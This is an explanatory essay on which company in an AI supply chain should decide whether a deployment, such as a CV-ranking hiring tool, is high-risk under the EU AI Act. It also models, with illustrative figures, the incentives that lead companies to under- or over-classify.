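# Who should decide whether an AI deployment is high-risk: the model provider, the integrator or the deployer

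## What does it mean to classify a deployment, and who could do it?

Several AI laws impose their heavier duties only on certain uses. The European Union's AI Act calls these uses high-risk and includes hiring and credit scoring among them. Classifying a deployment means deciding whether its use falls in this category. A company usually makes that decision first, and a regulator can check it later. It is not obvious which company should decide, because an AI product often passes through several firms before it affects anyone.

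### One model, one product, one employer

An AI hiring tool might involve three companies. Company M, the foundation model provider, trains a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to generate text) and sells access to it. Company I, the integrator, builds the model into a product that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Employer D, the deployer, buys the product and uses it to decide whom to interview.

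EU law has its own names for these parties. M is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. I is usually the provider of the AI system, because it markets the product under its own name. *Actors*, a guide by the Austrian regulator RTR, notes that the Act also uses the term "downstream provider" for a firm that builds a model into its own system. D is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The applicants are "affected persons", and RTR notes that the Act does not count them among its actors.

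The link from M to I is already ordinary business. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that train OpenAI's models further on their own legal data, in a market where such firms sell the specialised product. Real chains are also more complicated than the example. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 model providers and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 public documents. Many of these organisations are investors, chip makers or public bodies that would never classify anything, but the map shows how often one firm holds several roles. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. M, I and D are therefore best read as roles, so an employer that builds its own ranking tool on M's model is both I and D.

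### What each company can see

M knows what its model can do because it trained and tested it, but it may not know what customers do with it. If I downloads a copy and runs it on its own computers, M can't see how it is used. If M hosts the model, I's requests pass through M's servers and M could in principle read them, but the requests may not reveal their purpose. For example, a request to compare a CV with a job description might come from a recruiter choosing whom to interview or from an applicant trying to improve their CV.

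Companies keep some records of people outside the company. *Accountability Capture* (2025) reports a survey in which 41% of responses mentioned recording information about users of an organisation's algorithmic system, and 29% mentioned employees of other organisations. Only 9% mentioned other people affected by the system's outcomes, a group that would include D's applicants. The survey covered organisations with algorithmic systems, not model providers specifically, so it is only weak evidence of what M would hold.

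The integrator wrote the instructions that turn a general model into a ranking tool, chose what appears on the recruiter's screen and wrote the sales brochure, so it knows what the product is for. It knows less about the model itself and about how the deployer uses the product. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that a developer cannot probe a supplier's model as it could probe its own. If the integrator has to explain a ranking, it must build on whatever explanation the model provider supplies, and these explanations can get worse along the chain. The integrator also may never learn whether the deployer's recruiters read every CV or only the top five.

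D knows who got an interview and how often a recruiter overruled the ranking, and it can find out whether disabled applicants drop out more often than others. It knows much less about what produced the ranking. Companies steer a language model with standing instructions called system prompts, and according to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in the chain can see only the prompts it added. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives further reasons why the organisation using a system may not know its risks. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, or do not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks also arise only when the parts work together, so they first show up in use.

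*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives an invented example of such a combination, a company's mental health chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. One component fetches the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a bought-in service labels all this a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee ends up with a formal report on file. Neumann and Singh say that typically nobody in such a chain can observe all of it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls this limited view the accountability horizon.

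Most of this research, however, is about explaining or auditing what a system did, and classification requires fewer facts. To say whether a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, a company has to know that the tool ranks applicants, but not how the model weighs one CV against another. The gaps in what M, I and D can see matter for classification only where they hide what the system is used for.

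### Why the class attaches to a use and not to a model

M's model is not high-risk or low-risk in itself. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing on the law, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, illustrates the reason with facial recognition. The same software can help find missing children or keep a whole population under watch, depending entirely on what the deployer does with it.

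Even among hiring products, small differences can decide whether a product is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives many examples, and M's model could be part of every product in this table. "Exempt" means that the product falls under a listed use but does too little for the heavier duties to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and details may change because they are still a draft.

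| What the product does | Status in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and ranks applicants for recruiters | High-risk | The ranking is a primary input to the shortlist |
| Sorts incoming CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | The function is limited and has no material effect on selection |
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has set | Exempt | The task is narrow and hardly influences the application process |
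| Writes a job description and chooses the required qualifications itself | High-risk | The choice of qualifications affects who can succeed |
| Advises a candidate on how to fit a CV to a vacancy | Outside the class | The candidate runs it, beyond the employer's control |

I's product is the one in the first row. A customer can also move a product from one row to another. For example, D might buy the database tool and then find a way to make it score applicants. The product would then be high-risk as used but not as sold, so a law has to specify which of these determines its classification. The AI Act starts from the intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider offers the system.

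### Deciding, doing the work and paying

To ask who is "responsible" for a high-risk system is to run together three jobs that a law can give to different parties:

- making the classification, that is, deciding whether the use falls in the class;
- carrying out the duties that follow if it does;
- paying if the classification was wrong, whether through a fine, through compensation or by taking a product off the market.

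The AI Act already assigns the decision and some of the resulting work to different parties. Under the European Commission's draft, the provider assesses whether a system is high-risk and public authorities supervise, so in the example I decides. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that from 2 December 2027 certain deployers must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before using it. If D is one of them, how much work it has to do depends on I's classification.

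Timing also links the two jobs, because a late classification by one party can make the duties expensive or impossible for another to carry out. According to Fabiano, a provider's duties include risk management, control of the training data, technical documentation and built-in logging. I has to do much of this while designing the product. Suppose the law left the classification to D, and D concluded after buying the tool that its use was high-risk. I would then have to add logging to a finished product and reconstruct the reasons for design choices it had made months before.

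Who pays for the harm can be a separate question from both. Say that I calls its tool low-risk, D believes it, and an applicant later proves that the tool marked down people with disabilities. A law could fine I for the wrong answer and make D compensate the applicant it turned away, and D might then recover its money from I under their contract. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* contains an objection to any simple rule here, which is that it is legally incoherent to hold one company responsible for the whole of an outcome when several contributed to it. This is a serious argument about who should pay, but it has less force against having one company classify the deployment, because someone has to give a single answer however many companies added to the risk.

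### Two ways to get it wrong

Under-classification means treating a high-risk use as if it were not high-risk. When a hiring tool is under-classified, applicants bear most of the harm. The European Commission's draft mentions that a ranking tool could push down or exclude candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities. It explains that hiring is on the high-risk list because recruitment is the main way into the labour market and employers hold far more information than candidates do. Errors can stay hidden for a long time because rejected applicants do not see the ranking. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, adds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether an employer treated someone unfairly.

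D also suffers if it relied on I's answer, as does any competitor of I that classified a similar product correctly and bore the cost. A misclassified tool may still treat every applicant fairly, in which case the applicants have lost only the checks that would have shown it was fair.

Over-classification means treating a use as high-risk, or refusing to serve it, when it is not high-risk. It burdens I and D first, through paperwork and delay, and then whoever would have used the product. The Commission's draft presents the short, closed list of high-risk uses as a way to spare most systems in the listed areas an unnecessary burden. Refusal can do more damage than paperwork. If M banned all hiring-related uses of its model to be safe, I would lose its business. So would the firm that helps candidates with their CVs and a firm whose product checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording,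 which the draft also places outside the class. Applicants can lose from over-classification as well as from under-classification.

Complaints alone will give a biased picture of which of the two errors is more common, because the people harmed by one are less likely to notice it. A company that has to do needless compliance work knows about it and can complain to a regulator or legislator. An applicant ranked 40th out of 200 by a badly checked tool usually doesn't know there was anything to complain about.

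### Three tests for choosing the party

Three tests help to compare M, I and D as candidates for making the classification:

- Knowledge of the use: does the company know, when it has to decide, what the system will do and to whom?
- Interest in the answer: what does the company gain or lose from each answer, and above all from a wrong one?
- Capacity to judge: does the company have the people, the skill and the money to apply the legal class to the facts?

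Classifying a deployment takes both knowledge of how the system is used and the capacity to answer the legal question, and a party may have one without the other. The European Commission's draft treats the analysis and filtering of job applications as a continuum. Software that converts file formats, or sorts degrees into standard categories without weighing them, does preparatory work. Software that gives each applicant a suitability score is high-risk, and so is software that draws up a competence profile if the profile affects who makes the shortlist. A small employer may know exactly what its recruiters do with such a profile and still not know whether the software is high-risk. M can afford lawyers who could answer that question quickly, but only if someone told them what the recruiters do.

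A company can know the facts and understand the law and still have an interest in the wrong answer. I wants to sell its product, and a high-risk label makes the product more expensive to build, so I benefits from concluding that it is not high-risk. M may earn so little from any one hiring product that it would rather turn the customer away than pay to examine the case. D wants to fill vacancies cheaply, but it is also the company that a rejected applicant is most likely to sue. These are guesses based on each company's position, and penalties and compliance costs can change all of them.

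The tests also differ in how easily a law can fix a failure. A contract or statute can require the integrator to tell the model provider what the integrator's product does, and the deployer can hire a lawyer. A company's interest in a convenient answer is harder to correct from outside, because it lasts as long as the wrong answer costs less than the right one.

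## How does the EU AI Act assign the decision?

The AI Act assigns the decision to the provider of the AI system, which in the CV example is normally the integrator. The foundation model provider makes the decision only if it sells a finished AI system of its own, and the deployer only if it legally becomes a provider, for example by putting its own name on the product. The European Commission's draft guidelines also make the provider responsible for the assessment, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities.

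The Act's rules on classification fill about a page, so companies will probably rely on the European Commission's guidelines for details on how to apply them. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the guidelines were due by 2 February 2026 and that the public could comment on the draft until 23 June. No final version had appeared by early December 2026. Even a final version would leave providers with some legal risk, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

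### The provider's own description comes first

Classification begins with an AI system's intended purpose, which under Article 3(12) includes the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation are the evidence of that purpose.

A provider has some control over how its product is classified, but it can't avoid a high-risk classification just by leaving a use out of the manual. If an integrator describes its product as a document search tool in the technical documentation but promises recruiters the five best applicants in a brochure, the brochure counts too. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would also take that to include high-risk uses, unless the provider consistently excludes them.

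Adding a human reviewer doesn't change an AI system's purpose. In the European Commission's view, a ranking tool is still a ranking tool even if a recruiter checks every result. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is minor, which may help the provider claim an exception.

Selling the tool in pieces does not help either. Suppose I offers one module that extracts skills from a CV, another that compares them with a job description and a third that sorts the results. Each might look harmless alone, but under the draft they count as one system if together they materially influence the decision about an applicant. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. If D bought the three modules from different suppliers and connected them itself, D would probably be the provider of the whole system, because nobody else intended the combination.

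The provider has to decide whether a system is high-risk before putting it on the market or into service, so the decision can't take account of what a particular employer later does with the system.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

*Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out two ways for a system to become high-risk. The first, in Article 6(1), covers an AI system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Article 6(1) applies only if that product must pass a check by an outside body before sale.

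The European Parliament and Council narrowed this route in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the Act. Under the amendment, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that only assists users, improves performance or checks quality for reasons unrelated to safety does not qualify. However, if a fault in the component would endanger health and safety, it counts as a safety component whatever its purpose. For example, software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally fall outside the definition, but it would be included if a fault in it could injure a passenger.

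The European Parliament and Council said that the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and could make too many systems high-risk. They also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so that machinery law itself will contain the requirements for high-risk AI in machines.

The CV tool falls under the other route, Article 6(2) and Annex III, which classifies systems by their use. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Point 4(a) covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates.

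The legislature has already made much of the judgment about how dangerous a ranking tool is. The integrator only has to decide whether the product does one of the things on the list and, if it does, whether an exception applies.

### Four exceptions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider has to show that at least one of four conditions applies. The examples here follow the European Commission's draft:

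- The system performs a narrow procedural task. It might check an applicant's bar membership number against the official register and report "confirmed" or "not confirmed".
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter. An audit of anonymised hiring records would qualify.
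- It performs a preparatory task. It might find the legal provisions and internal guidelines that an official needs, without analysing the case itself.

The Commission reads all four exceptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Software that files documents into fixed folders performs a procedural task, but software that marks them as "useful" or "less useful" does not, because it makes a value judgment. An improvement may make a result clearer but may not materially change it. To decide whether a task is preparatory, the provider should consider how close the output comes to the final decision. General background information can qualify, but a recommendation on a specific case cannot.

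The draft does not allow a separate argument about harm. An integrator could not exempt its ranking tool by showing that the rankings are accurate and fair, because neither accuracy nor fairness is one of the four conditions. A system that meets a condition can be exempt even if some risk remains.

A system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four exceptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from a company's earlier hiring decisions. This tool would seem to fit the third exception, but it doesn't qualify if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because it is then profiling them. Merely grouping people by age or height is not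 necessarily profiling.

For hiring products, the profiling rule probably matters more than the exact limits of the exceptions. On any ordinary reading, a tool that predicts how well each applicant would do a job evaluates their personal aspects, so the integrator could not exempt it, however minor the prediction's role. The doubtful cases are products that handle CVs without assessing the people who wrote them.

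Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) write in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that both providers and deployers can rely on the exceptions in Article 6(3), and warn that companies may manipulate risk assessments to get a lower classification. However, the wording of the Act suggests that only the provider can use the exceptions. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document an exemption, and the Commission's draft describes the assessment as the provider's self-assessment. On this reading, if I sells its tool as high-risk, D can't avoid a deployer's duties by arguing that its own recruiters hardly look at the scores.

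### Documenting and registering an exemption

A provider that relies on an exception has to leave a record. Under Article 6(4) it must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and hand over the document if a national authority asks for it. The European Commission expects this document to contain:

- the system's intended purpose;
- the reason it falls within Annex III in the first place;
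- the exception that applies, and why;
- the reason the system does not profile people.

Article 49(2) also requires the provider to register itself and the exempted system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council kept this duty in 2026, calling registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but they removed two items from the form, a short summary of the reasons for the exemption and a list of the member states where the system was available. The entry still names the exception that the provider relies on. A deployer that looks up I's product can therefore learn that I considers its task preparatory, but would have to ask I for the reasoning.

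The duties to document and register an exception apply only to a provider that accepts that its system is on the Annex III list. A provider that thinks its system was never on the list has nothing to document under Article 6(4) and nothing to register. For example, if a provider decides that its product is a general document search tool with no role in recruitment, it leaves no entry for an authority or customer to question. A careless or dishonest provider would find this more convenient than claiming an exception, although its own sales material might contradict it.

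### Review by authorities

Article 80 of the AI Act sets out how a market surveillance authority checks a provider's decision to exempt a system under Article 6(3). If the authority has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk, it evaluates the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it must require the provider to bring the system into compliance, and it may set a deadline. If people also use the system in other member states, the authority informs those states and the Commission. The provider must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. If the provider fails to act, the authority can restrict the product or take it off the market.

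Under Article 80, a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk requirements is liable to a fine. If the provider made a mistake, Article 80 provides for a fine only if it then fails to bring the system into compliance in time. An authority that wants to punish the original classification must therefore establish why the provider chose it. A carefully reasoned assessment, written before the product went on sale, would help an honest provider defend its choice, as well as a dishonest one with good lawyers.

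Authorities may use the EU database to choose what to check. They can see there, for example, that a company has registered a CV product as preparatory. To find products that providers never registered, they would need complaints, advertisements or their own market research.

The reviewing authority is usually a national one. Since the 2026 amendment, however, the European Commission's AI Office has been the only supervisor of most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. If M sold its own CV-ranking product, the AI Office would review M's classification. I's product uses M's model, but the two companies are unrelated, so the national authority would normally review I's classification. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has at most four months to say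 whether it will act.

### Fines

Article 99 of the Act sets three levels of maximum fine:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for engaging in a prohibited AI practice;
- €15 million or 3% for breaching the listed duties of providers, deployers and certain others;
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The maximum is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. At the second and third levels, the 2026 amendment also applied the lower figure to small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown the definition of a medium-sized company.

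If the integrator has 80 employees and a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine at the second level is 3% of turnover, or €600,000. A large employer with a turnover of €2 billion that became a provider by rebranding the same tool could be fined up to €60 million.

A provider that wrongly treats a system as exempt will usually commit breaches that carry second-level fines, because it will not have done the work that a high-risk system requires. But the second level covers a list of specific duties that does not include documenting and registering an exemption. Member states therefore have to set their own penalties for a provider that skips those steps. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office wider powers over the systems it supervises, allowing it to impose second-level fines for breaches of any applicable provision, even one not on the list.

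### When another company becomes the provider

A provider can't control what happens to its product after the sale. Article 25(1) deals with this by turning another company into the provider. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, lists three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on that role:

- it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
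- it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its assessed purpose. Installing an update that the integrator had already assessed would not make the deployer a provider, but retraining the tool on the deployer's own past hiring decisions might, because the new data could introduce a bias that the integrator never tested for.

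The new provider takes on all of a provider's duties, and the old one stops being the provider of that specific system. This could leave an employer responsible for software it did not write and cannot inspect. The 2026 amendment therefore made the duty to cooperate more specific. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

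Article 25(4) covers suppliers further up the supply chain, including the foundation model provider. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system's provider that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Breaches of the cooperation duties in Article 25(2) and (4) now carry fines at the second level.

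M owes this help only once the system is high-risk, so Article 25(4) does little for an integrator that is still deciding how to classify its product. This seldom matters, because classification depends on what the product does. It would matter more if the integrator did not understand what the model contributed, for instance if a feature it regarded as a neutral summary in fact favoured some applicants.

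Under the third case in Article 25(1), a deployer that puts a product to a new use becomes the provider only if the new use is high-risk. Every deployer that repurposes a product therefore has to classify the new use to find out its own legal position, even though the Act makes the provider responsible for classification. Deployers often don't realise they have to do this.

### What remains for the deployer

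If D buys a high-risk tool from I and uses it without rebranding, substantially modifying or repurposing it, D remains a deployer. Article 26 then requires D to follow the instructions for use, have competent and trained people oversee the system, and make sure any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative. D must also monitor how the tool works, keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them.

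None of these duties requires D to check whether I classified the product correctly. The European Commission only advises deployers to look up any claimed exemption in the EU database before they buy. If I has exempted the tool, the high-risk duties do not apply to D either, so D has no reason under the AI Act to look further. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply to D.

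Public authorities have a firmer duty under Article 26(8). An authority that wants to use a high-risk system must register that use. If it finds that the system is not in the EU database, it must not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor.

Suppose a city council wants to buy I's ranking tool. If I accepts that the tool is high-risk but forgot to register it, the council will discover the omission when it checks. If I has registered the tool as exempt, the council will find an entry, and Article 26(8) does not require it to ask whether the exemption is sound. If I never accepted that the tool was on the Annex III list, there will be no entry, and the council will recognise the missing entry as a problem only if it realises for itself that the tool is high-risk.

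### When the rules start to apply

No company has to classify a system under these rules yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. They said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. According to the European Parliament's research briefing, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

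There is therefore no record of how providers classify AI systems under the Act or how often authorities overrule them. The Commission's examples show how it thinks companies should classify their systems, but they are weak evidence of what companies will do.

Many existing products will also stay outside the rules for some time. If a provider lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. A system counts as on the market from the first sale of its type and model, so the integrator could start selling its ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to new customers for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Software rarely stays unchanged for long, and switching to a new foundation model might well count as a significant change, but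 the provider would again be the first to judge that.

### Four versions of the CV tool

The following table applies these rules to four situations.

| Situation | Who classifies | What the answer should be |
|---|---|---|
| I sells a tool that ranks applicants | I | High-risk |
| I says that its tool only does a preparatory task | I, and an authority can overrule it | Exempt only if an exception really applies and the tool does not profile applicants |
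| D turns a general chatbot into a ranking tool | D, as the new provider | High-risk |
| D puts its own name on I's ranking tool | I before the first sale, then D as the new provider | High-risk |

The Act works best in the first situation. The integrator knows that its product ranks people. Annex III covers the product, and the European Commission uses a nearly identical one as an example of a high-risk system. The integrator has to classify the tool before selling it, and the deployer can rely on that classification as long as it uses the tool as intended.

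In the second situation, the answer depends on what the tool does. Suppose it shortens each CV to three lines for the recruiter. If it reproduces dates, employers and qualifications as the applicant gave them, it makes no assessment. If it selects the experience "most relevant to this vacancy", it assesses the applicant's fit for the job, and a recruiter who reads only the summary may never see what was left out. The integrator could believe in good faith that both versions are preparatory. It alone makes the decision at this stage, and nobody has to ask the deployer how its recruiters use the summaries.

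The third situation is the hardest to judge. Suppose D's personnel department writes a standing instruction that tells the chatbot to score every CV from one to ten, and gives this tool to all its recruiters. D has changed the purpose of a general system to a high-risk one, so it becomes the provider under Article 25(1). D may have built the tool in an afternoon, but it now needs a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

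The wording of Article 25(1) does not settle whether D becomes a provider if one recruiter pastes twenty CVs into the same chatbot and asks for the best five. This could count as a change of purpose by D. It could also count as misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose, and a single act of misuse may not be enough to give the system a new purpose. When the European Commission published its draft in May 2026, it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that would explain such cases in more detail.

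In the fourth situation, I has already classified the tool as high-risk, and D becomes the provider by putting its own name on it. The two companies can agree by contract to leave some or all of the work with I. The wording covers anyone who puts their name on a high-risk system, so it could apply to an employer that only wants its logo on the recruiters' screens as well as to a company that resells the tool.

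The case is harder if I wrongly registered the tool as exempt. Article 25(1) refers to a "high-risk AI system", and a tool that ranks applicants fits that description whatever its provider calls it. On that reading, D would become the provider of a high-risk system when it added its logo, even though the database listed the system as exempt. D would then have to give the authorities test results and technical documentation that I had never produced.

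## What would make a party classify honestly?

There is no record yet of how companies classify their systems under the AI Act, but we can work out what a company gains or loses from each classification. Tax authorities also have decades of data on taxpayers, who are in a similar position because they know the facts better than the authority does and pay more if they report them truthfully.

### A simple model

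The following model is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. A company has to label a use "high" or "low", and its choice depends on five quantities:

- q is the probability, in the company's own view, that the use is high-risk.
- C is the cost of the high-risk duties.
- s is the share of C that the company bears itself.
- p is the probability that an authority catches a wrong "low" label.
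- F is what the company loses if that happens, including the fine, lost sales and the cost of putting the product right.

A company pays s·C for certain if it labels a use "high". If it chooses "low" instead, it pays F only when the use really is high-risk and the authority finds out, so the expected cost is q·p·F. A company that cares only about money will therefore choose "low" when q is below a threshold of s·C/(p·F). For example, a company with a threshold of 0.5 labels a use "low" whenever it thinks the use is less than 50% likely to be high-risk.

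The table shows three cases in which the duties cost €200,000 and a company caught with a wrong label loses €1 million.

| Case | s | p | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost, weak enforcement | 1 | 5% | 4 | The company always says "low" |
| Full cost, strong enforcement | 1 | 40% | 0.5 | The company picks the likelier answer |
| Small share of the cost, strong enforcement | 0.1 | 40% | 0.05 | The company says "high" to almost everything |

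A threshold of 4 means no evidence could persuade the company to say "high", because a probability can't exceed 1. Even if the company is certain its tool is high-risk, a "low" label saves it €200,000 and costs it only €50,000 on average.

The company that bears a tenth of the cost will instead label too many uses high-risk. A "high" label costs it €20,000. If it thinks a use is 10% likely to be high-risk, a "low" label has an expected cost of €40,000, so it chooses "high" and is wrong nine times out of ten. A foundation model provider might be in this position if it loses only a small profit on each doubtful customer it turns away. The same reasoning may help explain why banks send the authorities so many reports about harmless customers.

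### Why one fine can cause both errors

The penalty is €1 million in all three cases, but one company under-classifies everything and another over-classifies nearly everything. A legislature that sets the same fine for everyone in the supply chain should expect some companies to under-classify and others to over-classify.

The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Suppose missing a high-risk use does four times as much damage as burdening a harmless one. The best threshold is then 0.2, because a 20% chance of the larger loss is as bad as an 80% chance of the smaller one. If the authority catches 40% of wrong labels, a company that bears the whole cost of the duties will use that threshold when F is €2.5 million. A company that bears a tenth of the cost will use it when F is €250,000.

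In practice an authority would struggle to adjust fines in this way, because it can't easily observe the share s, which depends on how much the integrator can add to its price. If every seller of ranking tools does the high-risk work, they can all charge more, and employers pay for much of it. But if the integrator's competitors label their tools "low", it can't raise its price without losing customers. Classifying honestly therefore costs a company less when its competitors do the same.

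A legislature could also penalize companies for wrongly classifying a deployment as high-risk. The fines in the AI Act are not aimed at this error, and it would be strange to fine a company for taking too much care. But without some penalty, only its own share of the compliance costs stops a company from over-classifying.

### Deterrence

The model simplifies one by the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in some other way. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as burglary. On this view, offenders can have the same motives as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose.

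Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where Y is the offender's income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the value the person places on a given amount of money. The illustrative model leaves out U, so a 5% chance of losing €1 million counts the same as a 50% chance of losing €100,000. A cautious owner might fear the larger loss more. But a company with assets of €300,000 can't lose more than that, however large the fine.

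Legislators often find it easier to raise the fine than the chance of detection, since detection requires staff. However, Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment, and that none of the prominent theories of crime explained why. Becker also treats enforcement as something society has to pay for, so he asks how many offences should go unpunished. Catching 40% of wrong labels might cost more than it was worth.

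The AI Act's figures give a rough idea of how strongly it could deter wrong labels. If the integrator lost only its maximum fine of €600,000 and the duties cost €200,000, the authority would have to catch one wrong label in three before the integrator had a financial reason to label even an obvious ranking tool "high". Customers' claims could increase the loss, but the authority might impose less than the maximum fine.

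The deterrent is much weaker if the authority accepts that the integrator made an honest mistake and only requires it to fix the product. F is then roughly the cost of the work the integrator skipped, so for a company that bears the whole cost, the threshold is 1/p, which is never below 1. Such a company would do best to label every product "low" and wait for the authority to object. Doing the work late costs more, which helps somewhat. If it costs three times as much and the authority catches 40% of wrong labels, the threshold is about 0.83, so the integrator would at least label the obvious cases correctly.

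Companies would probably give false answers less often than the model predicts. Becker treats a person's willingness to break the law as a separate influence on behaviour, and many engineers and lawyers would refuse to sign a document they knew was false. Their reluctance matters less in doubtful cases, where a company can choose the cheaper answer without anyone lying.

### Coming forward after a wrong answer

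A company may also discover its error later, for instance when a new lawyer reads the file. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) propose charging offenders who report themselves slightly less than the penalty they would expect to pay on average if they stayed silent. If the fine is €1 million and the chance of detection is 5%, the expected penalty is €50,000, so a company would rather pay €49,000 for certain.

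This hardly weakens deterrence, because the offence costs a company almost as much on average as before. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to investigate companies that confess, and it can spend its time on the rest.

Self-reporting works less well for classification, because a company that admits its tool is high-risk must then also carry out the high-risk duties. Reducing the fine for companies that come forward therefore works only if they are likely enough to be caught otherwise. In the example, the duties cost €200,000. At a 5% chance of detection, the company would stay silent even if the authority waived the whole fine, because silence costs it only €50,000 on average. At 40%, silence costs €400,000 on average, so the company would come forward if the reduced fine were below €200,000.

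The discount also has to depend on whether a company reports its mistake before the authority finds it. If even the companies that are caught only have to make a correction, nobody gains anything by coming forward early. The AI Act's lenient treatment of mistakes could have this effect, although an authority might still treat an early report as evidence that the mistake was honest.

### Penalties can't replace knowledge

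So far, the company has had a reasonable idea of whether its use is high-risk. Suppose instead that a foundation model provider has 100 customers with products related to hiring. It knows that 20 of these products are high-risk, but it can't tell which ones, so q is 0.2 for every customer.

The provider labels all 100 products "low" if the threshold is above 0.2, missing 20 high-risk ones, and labels them all "high" if it is below 0.2, burdening 80 harmless ones. Raising the fine can move the provider from one policy to the other, but no fine can make it label only the 20 high-risk products "high".

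A penalty can give the provider a reason to find out what its customers' products do. Assume for simplicity that the provider bears the full cost of the duties and the authority catches 40% of wrong labels. If the provider labels everything "low", it loses an average of €80,000 per customer. If it knew the truth, it would pay €200,000 for 20 of the customers and nothing for the rest, an average of €40,000. It would therefore be willing to spend up to the difference, €40,000 per customer, to find out. If the authority caught only 5%, the provider would label even products it knew to be high-risk as "low", so the information would be worth nothing to it.

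This helps only if the provider can get the information. It can ask customers about their products, but they may have reasons to say that a product is harmless, and the provider often can't check their answers. A law that punishes only companies that knowingly give a wrong classification can discourage providers from asking, because a provider that never asks is then safer from punishment than one that does.

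The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a way to choose between parties with these different costs. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. It can do this by charging the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, which he called the "cheapest cost avoider". In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff asked more specifically which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result.

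In classification, the accident to avoid is a wrong label, and avoiding it mostly requires learning what the product does and getting legal advice. The integrator already knows what its ranking tool is for. The foundation model provider would have to ask every customer, and the deployer would have to question its supplier. But if the deployer has changed how it uses the tool, it already knows about the change, while the integrator might have to monitor its customers to discover it.

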